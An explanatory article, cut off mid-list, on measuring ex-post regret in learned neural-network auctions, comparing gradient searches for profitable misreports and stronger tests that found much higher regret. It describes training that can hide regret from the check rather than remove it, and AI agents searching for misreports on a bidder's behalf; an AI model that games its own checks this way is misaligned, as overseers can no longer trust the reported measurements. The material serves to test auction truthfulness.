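# Ex-post regret as a test of incentive compatibility in learned auctions when AI agents search for misreports

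## Truthful bidding and the definition of ex-post regret

Ex-post regret measures how far an auction falls short of truthfulness. It is the most a bidder could have gained in one auction by bidding something other than her true values, with the others' bids known and fixed. Researchers report it chiefly for learned auctions, in which a trained neural network uses the bids to determine who receives each item and how much each bidder pays. In these auctions, truthful bidding is usually only close to the best choice. Researchers compute regret by searching for profitable false bids, and an AI agent that bids on someone's behalf can run the same kind of search.

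### Bids, values and payments

In a sealed-bid auction, each bidder submits one bid without seeing the others, and a rule the seller announced in advance determines the outcome. Search engines sell advertising slots and governments sell debt in roughly this way.

A bidder's *value* for an item is the highest price she would be willing to pay for it. Values are *private* when each bidder knows her own and nothing the other bidders know would change it. For example, someone who wants a painting for her living room has a private value for it. Drilling rights fit the definition badly, because a rival's survey of the oil field would change what the rights are worth to everybody. In the standard model, the seller cannot see the values but knows the probability distribution they come from. In the usual test case in research on learned auctions, each value is drawn independently from the uniform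 distribution between 0 and 1.

With several items, a bidder could have a separate value for every combination of them. Much of the research avoids this by assuming *additive* values, so a bidder who values a lamp at 0.6 and a chair at 0.3 values the two together at 0.9. The assumption fails for a pair of shoes, since a left shoe alone is worth almost nothing. A valuation profile lists every bidder's true value for every item. An auction with n bidders and m items is called an n × m setting, so a profile in the 2 × 2 setting has four numbers.

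The auction's rule has two parts, and both depend on the whole list of bids b. The *allocation* gives the probability aᵢⱼ(b) that bidder i receives item j. For each item these probabilities add up to at most 1, and the seller keeps the item with whatever probability remains. The *payment* pᵢ(b) is what bidder i owes. Her *utility* is the value of what she can expect to receive, less what she pays:

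uᵢ(vᵢ; b) = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ(b) · vᵢⱼ − pᵢ(b)

Her true values vᵢ appear here only as weights on the items, and her bid affects the result only through the allocation a and the payment p. She has a reason to submit a misreport, a bid that differs from her values, if it gives her a better mix of allocation and payment.

Auction designers also nearly always require *individual rationality*, which means that a truthful bidder never ends up with negative utility, whatever the others bid. Without this condition, a seller could in theory raise any revenue by charging bidders who would be better off not taking part.

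### One item under two payment rules

Suppose a bidder values a single item at 0.80 and her one rival has bid 0.50. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so bidding 0.80 wins the item for 0.50 and earns 0.30. Any other bid above 0.50 also wins the item for 0.50, and any bid below 0.50 loses and earns nothing. If the rival had bid 0.90, truthful bidding would earn 0, and winning would mean paying 0.90 for an item worth 0.80. Her bid determines whether she wins but not the price she pays, so truthful bidding is a best response to every bid the rival could make.

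In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays her own bid. Suppose a bidder values the item at 0.80 and the highest rival bid is 0.50. Bidding 0.80 wins the item but earns her 0, while a bid of 0.51 earns 0.29 and a bid of 0.501 earns 0.299. A bid of 0.50 only ties, so she has no best bid, but she can get as close to earning 0.30 as she likes.

Ex-post regret is this gain, written for any auction. For bidder i at the valuation profile v it is

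rgtᵢ(v) = [max over b′ of uᵢ(vᵢ; (b′, v₋ᵢ))] − uᵢ(vᵢ; (vᵢ, v₋ᵢ))

where b′ runs over every bid she could submit and v₋ᵢ stands for the other bidders' values, which they report truthfully. The bracket is her utility from a best response, and the term after it is her utility from honesty. In the example the regret is 0 under the second-price rule and 0.30 under the first-price rule (with the maximum read as a least upper bound). Regret is never negative, because the truthful bid is itself one of the candidates b′.

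The first-price rule is common despite its positive regret. Balcan, Sandholm and Vitercik (2019), in *Estimating Approximate Incentive Compatibility*, observe that most real-world auctions are first-price, that the large display advertising exchanges had recently moved to that rule, and that nearly all auctions in which people bid on combinations of items can be manipulated. Their reasons include that such rules are easier to explain, and that the best-known truthful design for many items requires a bid on every bundle, which can be impractical to work out.

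Bids are harder for the seller to predict when an auction is not truthful. In a first-price auction, bidders shade their bids according to what they expect from each other. Curry, Goldstein and colleagues (2020) note in *Certifying Strategyproof Auction Networks* that even predicting the resulting equilibrium can be difficult, let alone designing an auction with a good one. With a truthful rule, the seller can forecast bids without a theory of the bidders' beliefs, an advantage that Bachrach, Chen and colleagues (2026) emphasise in *Revenue Guarantee Equivalence between Dominant-Strategy and Bayesian Mechanisms*.

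### Kinds of incentive compatibility

An auction is incentive compatible (also called truthful or strategyproof) when no bidder can gain by misreporting. Versions of this definition differ in how much the bidder knows about her rivals when she considers a misreport.

*Dominant-strategy* incentive compatibility is the most demanding. For every bidder i, all true values vᵢ, every misreport b′ and every list b₋ᵢ of the others' bids,

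uᵢ(vᵢ; (vᵢ, b₋ᵢ)) ≥ uᵢ(vᵢ; (b′, b₋ᵢ)).

*Ex-post* incentive compatibility replaces b₋ᵢ with v₋ᵢ in the same inequality, so truthful bidding must be best whatever the others' values are, provided that the others bid truthfully. The two conditions can differ when a rival's private information affects what the item is worth to the bidder. With private values they are equivalent, because rivals affect the bidder only through their bids, and any bids they might submit are also values they might have. A guarantee that covers all possible values therefore covers all possible bids.

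*Ex-interim* incentive compatibility, which economists usually call Bayesian, is an average. The bidder knows her own values but has only the distribution to go on for the others', and truthful bidding must be best on average over that distribution:

E[uᵢ(vᵢ; (vᵢ, v₋ᵢ))] ≥ E[uᵢ(vᵢ; (b′, v₋ᵢ))], for every vᵢ and b′, averaging over v₋ᵢ.

*Ex-ante* incentive compatibility, in the form Balcan and colleagues use, also averages over the bidder's own values. The inequality must hold for each fixed misreport b′, as if she had to choose one bid before learning what the items were worth to her.

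Each condition has an approximate version, γ-incentive compatibility, which subtracts γ from the right-hand side of the inequality so that γ caps the gain from misreporting. How large γ must be depends heavily on the condition. One example is a first-price auction with two bidders whose values are uniform between 0 and 1. If the rival bids truthfully, a bid of b wins with probability b.

| Sense | What the bidder knows when she picks her misreport | Smallest γ that works |
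|---|---|---|
| Dominant-strategy or ex-post | Her value and the rival's bid | 1 (value 1, rival at 0, a bid just above 0) |
| Ex-interim | Her value | 0.25 (value 1, a bid of 0.5) |
| Ex-ante | Neither | 0.0625 (a bid of 0.25 every time) |

Most papers on learned auctions report none of these caps. *Optimal Auctions through Deep Learning* (Dütting, Feng and colleagues, 2017) uses the *expected* ex-post regret, which is the average of rgtᵢ(v) over valuation profiles drawn from the distribution. In the first-price auction above, it is 1/6, or about 0.167.

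Expected ex-post regret is the average of the bidder's maximum gain against each rival bid, while the ex-interim gain is the maximum of her average gain. Consider again the bidder with value 0.80. If she knows only the distribution of the rival's bid, she maximises b(0.80 − b) by bidding 0.40 and gains 0.16. If she sees the rival's bid each time and just tops it whenever it is below 0.80, she gains 0.32 on average, twice as much. Expected ex-post regret is always at least as large as the ex-interim gain, because a bidder who sees the rival's bid can adjust her own to it.

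That makes expected ex-post regret the stricter test for any one type of bidder. But it also averages over the bidder's own values, while the ex-interim cap has to hold for the worst of them. This is why the ex-interim figure in the table is 0.25, larger than the 0.167 for expected ex-post regret. The average can be low even when a few types have a large incentive to lie, if many others have none. Balcan and colleagues accordingly describe their own estimates and those of Dütting and colleagues as complementary.

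Regret cannot be negative, so if its average is zero, it can be positive only on a set of profiles with probability zero. A network's outputs vary continuously with the bids, which rules out even those exceptions when the distribution covers every possible profile. Dütting and colleagues state that, under the same condition on the distribution, an auction is dominant-strategy incentive compatible exactly when every bidder's expected ex-post regret is zero.

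When average regret is small but positive, the equivalence is looser. Curry and colleagues argue that low expected regret still implies approximate truthfulness, even though the formula lets only one bidder change her bid, because any strategic bid a rival might make could also be an honest one. They are right that the same bid profiles can occur, but rivals who shade their bids make some profiles more common than the value distribution would. If the auction's regret is concentrated in those profiles, a bidder faces higher average regret than the paper reports.

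### Why designers train auctions

If truthful auctions were easy to write down, nobody would need to measure regret. For a single item they are. Roger Myerson showed in 1981 how to find the truthful auction with the highest expected revenue when the bidders' values are independent. His method replaces each value v by a *virtual value*,

φ(v) = v − (1 − F(v)) / f(v),

where F(v) is the probability that a bidder's value is at most v and f is the density. The subtracted term accounts for the money the seller must leave to bidders with higher values to keep them honest. If φ rises with v, the item goes to the bidder with the highest virtual value, provided it is not negative. When all bidders share one distribution, as Bachrach and colleagues recall, the result is simply a second-price auction with a reserve price, a minimum below which the seller keeps the item. For uniform values φ(v) = 2v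 − 1, so the reserve is 0.5, and with two bidders the expected revenue is 5/12, about 0.417, against 0.333 without a reserve.

When bidders' values are correlated, the natural extension of Myerson's rule is often no longer truthful, and the optimal auction is hard even to approximate (Guo, Liu and Conitzer, 2026, *Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions to Correlated Bidders via Neural Network Interpolation*).

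There is much less theory for auctions of two items. Running Myerson's auction separately for each item, with two bidders and uniform values between 0 and 1, earns about 0.833, but researchers have found truthful auctions that earn about 0.876. Mikami (2026), in *Optimality of Separate Selling with Finite-Support Values*, gives two reasons why the multi-item problem is difficult. A seller of several items can tailor terms to combinations of values, through discounts for bundles or lotteries over items, which makes the problem hard even with one buyer. Competition adds to the difficulty, because giving an item to one bidder means forgoing revenue from another.

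The smallest such case, with two bidders and two items whose values are uniformly distributed, was unsolved for decades. In November 2026, Okada and Mikami (2026) solved part of it in *Revenue-optimal auctions for two additive bidders with two uniformly valued items*. Their proof covers values uniform between c and c + 1 for any c of at least 91/15 (about 6.07), so it applies when even the lowest possible value for an item is high.

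The core of the optimal auction offers each bidder prices that depend only on the rival's bid. One item costs the rival's bid for it plus 1/3, and both cost the sum of the rival's bids. Suppose a bidder values the items at 0.9 and 0.2 and the rival bids 0.4 and 0.6. She can have the first item for 0.73, the second for 0.93 or both for 1.00. She gets the first item, because she gains 0.17 from it and 0.10 from the pair. Her bid can't change the prices, so she has no reason to misstate her values. The full auction adds a reserve price for the pair, slightly above 2c.

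For values between 0 and 1, the case most papers on learned auctions use, Okada and Mikami prove this auction (without the reserve) optimal only if the seller must sell both items. It then earns 637/810, about 0.786, which is less than two separate auctions with reserves earn. The right to withhold an item is evidently worth a good deal when values can be close to zero. The optimal revenue with that right is unknown, but it lies between the 0.876 that a learned auction has reached and an upper bound of 0.892 that Jiang, Parkes and Wang (2026) computed in *Duality for Optimal Multi-Item, Multi-Bidder Auction Design*.

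Other exact solutions depend on equally special assumptions. Liu, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Optimal Multi-Item Auctions with I.I.D. Values*, give an explicit optimal auction for any number of bidders and items, but only when each value is one of two numbers. They show that once the number of possible values can grow, computing the optimal revenue is #P-hard, even for a single buyer. A #P-hard problem is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any puzzle whose solutions are easy to check.

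A brute-force alternative is to restrict the values to a grid and solve a linear program, a standard optimisation method that would return the exact optimum for the grid, but the program can become very large. With two bidders, three items and five possible values per item, there are 5⁶ = 15,625 valuation profiles. Each profile requires six allocation probabilities and two payments, which makes 125,000 unknowns. Each profile also requires a truthfulness constraint for each of the 125 reports that each bidder could make, close to four million constraints in all. Dütting and colleagues needed 69 hours to solve this program. They trained a neural network for the same setting in just over nine hours, and its regret was lower than that of the linear program's auction, which is truthful only among the grid values.

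Their network, RegretNet, represents the allocation and the payments directly, and training adjusts it to raise revenue while pushing the expected ex-post regret towards zero. Training therefore reduces the incentive to misreport but doesn't prove that the auction is truthful. Revenue figures can be misleading as a result, because researchers compute them assuming that everyone bids honestly. Jiang and colleagues compared RegretNet with the known optimum in a setting with two bidders and two items, where each value is either 3 or 4. No truthful auction can earn more than 7.4774 in this setting. RegretNet's revenue was 7.5017, with an incentive violation of about 0.005, so part of that revenue depends on bidders passing up gains from misreporting.

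### A maximum over infinitely many bids

How useful regret is then depends on how well one can measure it. Computing it exactly would mean finding a maximum over a continuum of possible bids at every one of a continuum of valuation profiles, but a test can try only finitely many bids at finitely many profiles.

In the earlier first-price auction, where the bidder's value is 0.80 and the rival bids 0.50, a tester who tries the bids 0, 0.25, 0.50, 0.75 and 1 finds a gain only at 0.75, which earns 0.05. The tester therefore reports an empirical regret of 0.05, although the true regret is 0.30. At a given profile, a search can underestimate regret by missing a better misreport, but it cannot overestimate regret, because any gain it finds is real.

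A test can also miss regret because of the profiles it samples. If an auction has large regret in a region that contains one in ten thousand profiles, a test on a thousand random profiles will miss that region about nine times in ten.

Unlike the tester, a bidder has only one auction to consider and can spend all her effort on it. If she is an AI agent or uses one, her search for a profitable misreport may be better than the search behind the published regret figure. How much, then, can a finite test certify about the maximum gain over infinitely many possible bids?

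## How a gradient search estimates regret

For a single item, a tester can come very close to the largest gain by trying a thousand evenly spaced bids. With ten items, the same spacing gives 10³⁰ combinations, and the tester would need to try them for every bidder in every test profile. Researchers therefore use *gradient ascent*. Because the auction is a neural network, a computer can calculate which small change to a bid would raise the bidder's utility fastest. Gradient ascent makes that change, recalculates from the new bid, and repeats.

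RegretNet, the network with which Dütting and colleagues started research on learned auctions, uses the gradient search twice. A short search during training estimates the regret to be penalised, and a much longer one after training produces the published regret estimate.

### RegretNet's two networks

RegretNet's allocation network takes all the bids as input and, for each item, computes a score for every bidder and for a dummy bidder, which represents the seller keeping the item. A softmax function turns each item's scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the sum of these powers. The probabilities add up to 1 whatever the network's weights are, so the auction never allocates more of an item than there is.

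The payment network produces a fraction p̃ᵢ between 0 and 1 for each bidder. She pays that fraction of what the allocation is worth according to her own bid:

pᵢ(b) = p̃ᵢ(b) · Σⱼ aᵢⱼ(b) · bᵢⱼ

Suppose a bidder bids 0.9 and 0.2 for two items, and the allocation network gives her the first with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.5. At her bids, this allocation is worth 0.72 + 0.10 = 0.82. If the auction charges her a fraction 0.6 of that value, she pays 0.492. An honest bidder never pays more than her allocation is worth to her, so individual rationality also holds for every setting of the weights.

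Truthfulness is not guaranteed, because the winner pays a fraction of her own bid, much as in a first-price auction. To imitate a second-price auction in which the rival has bid 0.50, the payment network must learn in training to output a fraction of 0.625 when the winner bids 0.80 and 0.50 when she bids 1.00, so that the price stays at 0.50. If the fraction were still 0.625 at a bid of 0.70, a bidder with value 0.80 could bid 0.70, pay 0.4375 and gain 0.0625 over bidding truthfully.

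Dütting and colleagues also built versions for bidders who want only one item and for bidders who bid on bundles. In both, each allocation probability is the smallest of several softmax outputs, which keeps the totals for each bidder and each item within bounds.

Training minimises the loss

C(w) = −(average revenue) + Σᵢ λᵢ · r̂gtᵢ(w) + (ρ/2) · (Σᵢ r̂gtᵢ(w))²

where w stands for the weights of both networks and r̂gtᵢ is bidder i's empirical regret, averaged over a batch of profiles. The multiplier λᵢ works as a price on regret. After every hundred batches, λᵢ goes up by ρ times bidder i's current regret, so regret becomes more expensive for as long as any of it remains. This is the *augmented Lagrangian* method. (Some later papers square each bidder's regret separately in the last term.) In the experiments, ρ started at 1 and rose after every second pass over 640,000 training profiles. Early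 in training the network mostly improves revenue, and later it mostly reduces regret.

The regret in this loss is an estimate from an inner search, which runs again for every batch.

### The search, step by step

To test one bidder at one valuation profile, the search holds her true values and the other bidders' bids fixed and proceeds as follows.

1. Draw L starting bids at random from the allowed range, for example between 0 and 1 for each item.
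2. At each starting bid, compute the gradient of her utility with respect to the bid and move the bid a little way along it: b ← b + γ · ∇uᵢ(vᵢ; (b, v₋ᵢ)). The gradient lists how fast utility rises with the bid on each item.
3. If the bid on some item has left the allowed range, clip it back to the nearest end.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until each bid has made R moves.
5. Of the L final bids, keep the one with the highest utility and subtract the utility of bidding truthfully.

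The *learning rate* γ sets how far a bid moves for a given slope. It is unrelated to the tolerance γ in γ-incentive compatibility. Many implementations replace the plain move in step 2 with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each move by the size of recent gradients, so that a bid moves roughly γ per step whether the slope is steep or gentle.

Dütting and colleagues computed their published figures using 1,000 starts and 2,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.1, on 10,000 test profiles. This takes 10¹¹ gradient computations in the 5 × 10 setting, which helps to explain why later researchers used smaller searches.

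Like any search, this one gives only a lower bound on the true regret at the profiles tested, because the bid b̂ that it returns cannot beat the best one:

uᵢ(vᵢ; (b̂, v₋ᵢ)) − uᵢ(vᵢ; (vᵢ, v₋ᵢ)) ≤ rgtᵢ(v)

The search gives a lower bound on regret for every choice of L, R and γ, and averaging over profiles preserves that bound. A longer search may bring the estimate closer to the true regret, but the estimate may also stop rising because every run is stuck at the same suboptimal point. An upper bound requires a different tool, such as the solver that Guo and colleagues use to check the RegretNet auctions they train for comparison.

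### How later models search

Running a new search for every profile is wasteful, because two nearly identical profiles should have nearly identical best misreports. In *Auction learning as a two-player game*, Rahme, Jelassi and Weinberg (2020) therefore trained a second network, the misreporter, that takes in a valuation profile and produces a misreport for every bidder in a single pass. Training their model, ALGnet, alternates between 100 updates to the misreporter, which make its bids more profitable, and one update to the auction.

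Rahme and colleagues also wanted to get rid of RegretNet's schedule for λ and ρ, which needs separate tuning for each setting. When they trained RegretNet in the 5 × 10 setting with the schedule for the 1 × 2 setting, revenue fell by about 30%. Their replacement loss has no schedule:

−(√revenue − √regret) + regret

The formula (√revenue − √regret)² comes from a result about auctions with one bidder. Suppose the seller cuts every price by a fraction ε and lets the bidder pick the outcome she likes best at the new prices. She then has no reason to lie. The discount is also larger on expensive outcomes, which limits how far she moves towards cheap ones. The seller keeps at least (1 − ε)(revenue − regret/ε), which equals (√revenue − √regret)² at the best choice of ε. An auction with revenue 1.00 and regret 0.01 therefore scores 0.81, while one with revenue 1.01 and regret 0.02 scores only about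 0.75. Rahme and colleagues also applied the formula to auctions with several bidders, but they noted that whether the result extends to them was a major open problem.

The misreporter's last layer keeps its bids inside the allowed range, so they give a lower bound on regret, as in any other search. But it produces only one bid per bidder at each profile, and that bid varies smoothly with the profile. Where the best misreport jumps from one region of bids to another, a smooth function has to pass through the poor bids in between.

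*Optimal-er Auctions through Attention* (Ivanov, Safiulin and colleagues, 2022) introduces RegretFormer, which keeps the gradient search but changes the auction network. The network uses attention layers, the building block of large language models, to relate each bid to the other bids on the same item and to the same bidder's bids on other items. The order of the bids makes no difference, and one network can handle auctions of different sizes. Instead of a schedule, the designer sets a regret budget as a share of revenue, such as 0.001. The penalty on regret rises when estimated regret is over budget and falls when it is under.

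With that budget in the 3 × 10 setting, RegretFormer's revenue was 6.121 and RegretNet's was 5.590. Ivanov and colleagues recognized that this comparison might be misleading. The search computes gradients through the auction network itself, so two architectures with equal regret estimates may differ in actual regret. RegretFormer's revenue might have been higher only because its regret was harder to find.

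"Optimal-er Auctions through Attention" used two tests to check whether the search was missing profitable misreports. One, the *cross-misreport* test, took the misreports found against one network and tried them on another. If misreports found against RegretNet earned more against RegretFormer than those found against RegretFormer itself, the search on RegretFormer must have missed better misreports. In the 3 × 10 setting, RegretFormer's own misreports gave a regret of 0.00222, and those from the other networks gave 0.00178. In all five settings, its own misreports did better than the others or came within a standard deviation of them.

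For the other check, Ivanov and colleagues trained a RegretNet to copy a RegretFormer's outputs, searched the copy for misreports and tried those on the original. They conclude that the copy's misreports were never substantially better than those found by searching the original directly. The 2 × 3 setting is a doubtful case, though, because the copy's misreports gave a regret of 0.00129, a third more than the 0.00097 from the original's own. The difference is larger than the average standard deviation between runs, 0.00018.

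Another model, CITransNet, also uses attention and takes in background information about bidders and items. Duan, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *A Context-Integrated Transformer-Based Neural Network for Auction Design*, tested it with 100 starts of 200 steps each. You, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Gap Between Estimated and True Regret*, compared the test settings of all four models and found no common standard. The last two columns below are derived from their comparison.

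| Model | Starts L | Steps R | Learning rate γ | Gradient steps per bidder and profile (L × R) | Distance covered on a slope of 1 (γ × R) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RegretNet | 1,000 | 2,000 | 0.1 | 2,000,000 | 200 |
| ALGnet | 300 | 300 | 0.001 | 90,000 | 0.3 |
| RegretFormer | 1 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 1,000 | 100 |
| CITransNet | 100 | 200 | 0.001 | 20,000 | 0.2 |

RegretFormer's test takes 1/2,000 as many gradient steps as RegretNet's. ALGnet and CITransNet start from many more points than RegretFormer, but their bids can move only slightly from those points. For example, at ALGnet's settings, a plain gradient step on a slope of 0.1 moves a bid by 0.0001, so all 300 steps move it by 0.03.

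### Where the search goes wrong

A gradient search can fail on the first-price auction from earlier, where the bidder's value is 0.80, the rival bid is 0.50 and the true regret is 0.30. The bidder's utility from a bid b is 0 if b is below 0.50 and 0.80 − b if b is above it. A search that starts below 0.50 never moves, because the slope there is zero. Above 0.50 the slope is −1, so the search lowers the bid towards the best one and then past it.

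With RegretNet's learning rate of 0.1, a search that starts at a bid of 0.95 moves to 0.85, 0.75, 0.65, 0.55 and 0.45. At 0.45 the bidder loses the item, so the utility and its slope are both zero and the search stays there. Every other start above 0.50 ends the same way. If the search compares only final bids, it reports a regret of 0 however many starts it uses. Recording the best bid along the way would fix this.

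With ALGnet's settings, a search that starts at 0.95 has only reached 0.65 after 300 steps, for a gain of 0.15. A search that starts just above 0.80 stops just above 0.50. Among 300 random starts, there is about a 95% chance that at least one lies between 0.80 and 0.81, in which case the test finds a gain of at least 0.29. The setting with far fewer steps therefore gives the better answer here, but only by luck, because the right number of steps depends on where the cliff is, which the tester doesn't know.

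A neural network's outputs vary continuously, but they can change very steeply. Suppose the probability of winning climbs from 0 to 1 between bids of 0.495 and 0.505. A step of 0.1 will usually skip that interval. If a bid does land inside it, the slope of the bidder's utility there is around 30, and the next plain gradient step moves the bid to the top of its range.

Networks also have nearly flat regions. When a softmax gives a bidder an item with probability 0.001, a small increase in her score raises that probability by only about a thousandth as much. A search that starts from a bid that almost never wins therefore has almost no gradient to follow.

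With several items, the search can also get stuck at a local maximum, a bid that no small change can improve although a better bid exists elsewhere. For example, lowering the bid on one item might gain 0.01, and lowering the bids on five items together might gain 0.05, but lowering only two or three of them loses money. A search that starts near the smaller gain will stop there.

Random starts are the usual remedy for local peaks, and they work well in one dimension. With ten items, the chance that a random start lies within 0.1 of the best misreport on every item is at most 0.2¹⁰, about one in ten million. The search can still succeed if the gradient leads there from farther away, but a thousand starts do not guarantee that it will. You et al. attribute much of the sensitivity to L, R and γ to this many-peaked landscape.

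Training can make all of these problems worse, because the loss penalises only the regret that the search finds. The weights can reduce the penalty by changing so that a profitable misreport stops being profitable, or so that the search no longer finds it. The second change sacrifices less revenue, since the auction keeps the extra revenue it gained by violating incentive compatibility.

The training search is weak enough that this could happen. RegretNet keeps one misreport for each bidder in each training profile, updates it with 25 gradient steps whenever the profile comes up, and starts from the result on the next pass. RegretFormer's training search takes 50 steps.

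Ivanov and colleagues measured how a longer search changes the regret estimate. They trained three architectures in five settings with two regret budgets, then compared the 50-step estimates from training with 1,000-step estimates on fresh profiles. The longer search found higher regret in 26 of the 30 cases. The largest gap was for RegretNet in the 3 × 10 setting with a budget of 0.0001, where the training estimate was 0.9 times the budget and the 1,000-step estimate was 3.71 times the budget.

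RegretNet's standard test differs greatly from its training search because it uses a thousand times as many starts. RegretFormer's test only runs its training search for longer, with one start and the same optimiser and learning rate. If training produces a network whose regret that search misses, the test has a good chance of missing it too. A more thorough search by You and colleagues found many times the regret that RegretFormer's own test had reported.

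### The same mistake in image recognition

In a footnote, Dütting and colleagues remark that their search for misreports resembles adversarial learning. They mean research on *adversarial examples*, inputs altered slightly to make a neural network fail, such as a photograph with a few changed pixels that a classifier mislabels. An attacker finds one by using gradient ascent on the classifier's error, adjusting the picture as the regret search adjusts the bid. Researchers measure a defence by how often the classifier is still right after the attack, so a poor search makes the system look better than it is, as it does with regret.

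By 2018 this had misled much of the field. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner studied the defences at that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, that had no formal proof. Seven of the nine relied on *obfuscated gradients*, meaning they blocked the attack by spoiling the gradients it needed, but the harmful inputs still existed. The three researchers designed attacks that got around each kind of obfuscation.

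The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) lists the kinds of gradients that can mislead a search, and most have a counterpart in auctions. *Shattered* gradients are missing or wrong because some step of the computation isn't differentiable, as happens in a first-price auction at the bid where the bidder starts to win and their utility jumps. *Vanishing* gradients are close to zero, as happens when a softmax output is close to 0 or 1, and *exploding* gradients are so large that they disrupt the search. *Stochastic* gradients come from randomness inside the network and matter less here, since RegretNet computes its probabilities without any random step.

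Searching for a misreport is harder than attacking an image classifier in that a bidder may submit any bid, so her best misreport can be far from her true values, whereas the attacker considers only small changes to a given picture. But the search has far fewer dimensions, since a bid in the 3 × 10 setting has ten numbers and a picture has thousands of pixels.

*Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) describes a warning sign for obfuscated gradients that researchers on adversarial examples use. A *white-box* attack uses the network's own gradients, and a *black-box* attack does not. The white-box attacker has more information and should do better, so if the black-box attack succeeds where the white-box attack fails, the gradients are probably misleading. The cross-misreport test applies the same reasoning to auctions, because misreports from another network do not depend on the gradients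 of the network under test.

Testing networks on each other's misreports has exposed at least one bad estimate of regret. When Ivanov and colleagues trained networks on a mixture of ten auction sizes, EquivariantNet, an earlier design that also ignores the order of bids, earned the most revenue. Misreports from the other networks then showed that its regret was about 0.0099, roughly two and a half times RegretFormer's.

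Passing the cross-misreport test is much weaker evidence than failing it. The misreports in the test all come from the same kind of single-start search, so the test leaves out any misreport that this search misses on every network. You and colleagues therefore call such checks necessary but not sufficient. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) reached the same conclusion about image classifiers in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*. Researchers had come to treat a list of five typical symptoms as a complete test for obfuscated gradients, but a defence could pass it even when its robustness came mainly from obfuscation.

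## Stronger searches and the regret they found

A search for misreports can't overestimate regret, so an outsider can check a published figure by searching the same network harder. In January 2026, You et al. did this for RegretNet, ALGnet, RegretFormer and CITransNet, using each model's official code. Their "original regret" comes from rerunning each model's own test, and it sometimes differs from the published figure. For the first three models, they drew all values uniformly between 0 and 1 and averaged the regret over 10,000 test profiles. They report regret in thousandths, so 1.62 means 0.00162.

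### Three networks, three tests

In the 3 × 10 setting, You and colleagues ran the tests from RegretNet, ALGnet and RegretFormer on each of the three networks. They left out CITransNet because its values follow a different distribution. Each column of the table shows one trained network, and only the search changes from row to row.

| Test | Regret found in RegretNet | Regret found in ALGnet | Regret found in RegretFormer |
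|---|---|---|---|
| RegretNet's test (1,000 starts, 2,000 steps, learning rate 0.1) | 1.62 | 4.78 | 10.59 |
| ALGnet's test (300 starts, 300 steps, 0.001) | 0.40 | 1.56 | 144.02 |
| RegretFormer's test (1 start, 1,000 steps, 0.1) | 1.55 | 3.89 | 5.17 |

Every entry is a lower bound on regret, so the best estimate for each network is the largest number in its column. For ALGnet, that number is three times the regret measured with its own test, and for RegretFormer it is 28 times.

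No test was the best for all three networks. ALGnet's test was the weakest on RegretNet and ALGnet but the strongest on RegretFormer, where it found nearly 14 times as much regret as RegretNet's test with 22 times fewer gradient steps. The likely reason is its lower learning rate, since steps a hundredth of the size are less likely to skip a narrow range of profitable misreports. But the experiment changes all three settings at once, so it can't isolate the cause.

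You et al. next varied the starts and the steps separately in ALGnet's test. The table shows the regret they found after each number of steps.

| Setting and starts | 100 steps | 300 | 500 | 1,000 | 1,500 | 2,000 | Hours for 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10, 300 starts | 0.14 | 1.56 | 3.89 | 4.63 | 4.66 | 4.67 | 13.9 |
| 3 × 10, 1,000 starts | 0.17 | 2.59 | 4.46 | 4.77 | 4.78 | 4.78 | 47.6 |
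| 5 × 10, 300 starts | 0.15 | 2.61 | 4.81 | 5.10 | 5.15 | 5.16 | 62.7 |
| 5 × 10, 1,000 starts | 0.38 | 3.65 | 5.05 | 5.22 | 5.23 | 5.24 | 216.9 |

In the first row, the estimate rises 33-fold between 100 and 2,000 steps. ALGnet's standard test stops at 300 steps, when the estimate is a third of its final value. Most of the rise is over by 1,000 steps, which fits the learning rate of 0.001. Where the slope is 1, a thousand steps at that rate move a bid by 1, the full width of the allowed range. A search with fewer steps ends before many bids have reached a better one.

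A thorough test takes a lot of computing time. The search in the last row took nine days of computing for a single network, whereas a search with 300 starts and 100 steps took 3 hours and found about a thirty-fifth of the regret.

You and your colleagues call the 5.24 at the end of the last row the true regret, but the data can't establish that. A flat row means that more steps of the same search would add little, though a different search might still find more. In the 3 × 10 setting, the estimate was already flat at 4.67 when extra starts raised it to 4.78.

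### Misreporting one item at a time

A check that uses no gradients avoids the problem of choosing a learning rate. You and colleagues built one by letting a bidder misreport her value for a single item while she bids truthfully on the rest. For bidder i and item j, the single-item regret is

rgtᵢⱼ(v) = [max over b′ⱼ of uᵢ(vᵢ; (b′ⱼ, vᵢ,₋ⱼ, v₋ᵢ))] − uᵢ(vᵢ; (vᵢ, v₋ᵢ))

where vᵢ,₋ⱼ stands for her true values for the other items. With only one number to vary, a tester can simply try a thousand evenly spaced bids. For ten items, that makes 10,000 bids per bidder and profile instead of 10³⁰.

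The largest of the single-item regrets is a true lower bound on the bidder's regret:

rgtᵢ(v) ≥ maxⱼ rgtᵢⱼ(v)

The bids that misstate one item are a subset of all the bids she could submit, so the maximum over all her bids is at least as large as the maximum over that subset.

This bound shows that ALGnet's standard test can understate regret, without needing a better gradient search. In the 3 × 10 setting, the test found a regret of 1.56, but the single-item bound is 2.17, so the test missed gains that a bidder could get by changing one number. In the 5 × 10 setting, the test found 2.48 and the bound is 2.49.

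The bound can be far too low when a bidder gains a little on each of several items. You et al. therefore also report the sum of the single-item regrets, which they call the *item-wise regret*. It is a rough guide to the true regret but can be higher or lower. Suppose a bidder can get a discount of 0.05 by underbidding on either a lamp or a chair, and underbidding on both gives no further discount. Her true regret is 0.05, but the sum is 0.10. If she instead gets the discount only by underbidding on both, her true regret is still 0.05, but each single-item regret is 0, and so is the sum.

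The first kind of error is limited because none of the m single-item regrets can exceed the true regret, so their sum is at most m times the true regret. The second kind has no such limit. You et al. expect it to be severe only in auctions that badly violate incentive compatibility, but those are the auctions a tester most needs to catch.

### Better starting points

The single-item results are more useful as places to start a gradient search. You and colleagues call their procedure *item-wise guided gradient refinement*. For each bidder and profile, it runs gradient ascent from these bids:

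- one bid that combines the best single-item misreports for all m items;
- m bids, each using the best misreport for one item and the true values for the others;
- k copies of the combined bid with random noise added;
- k copies of the truthful bid with random noise added;
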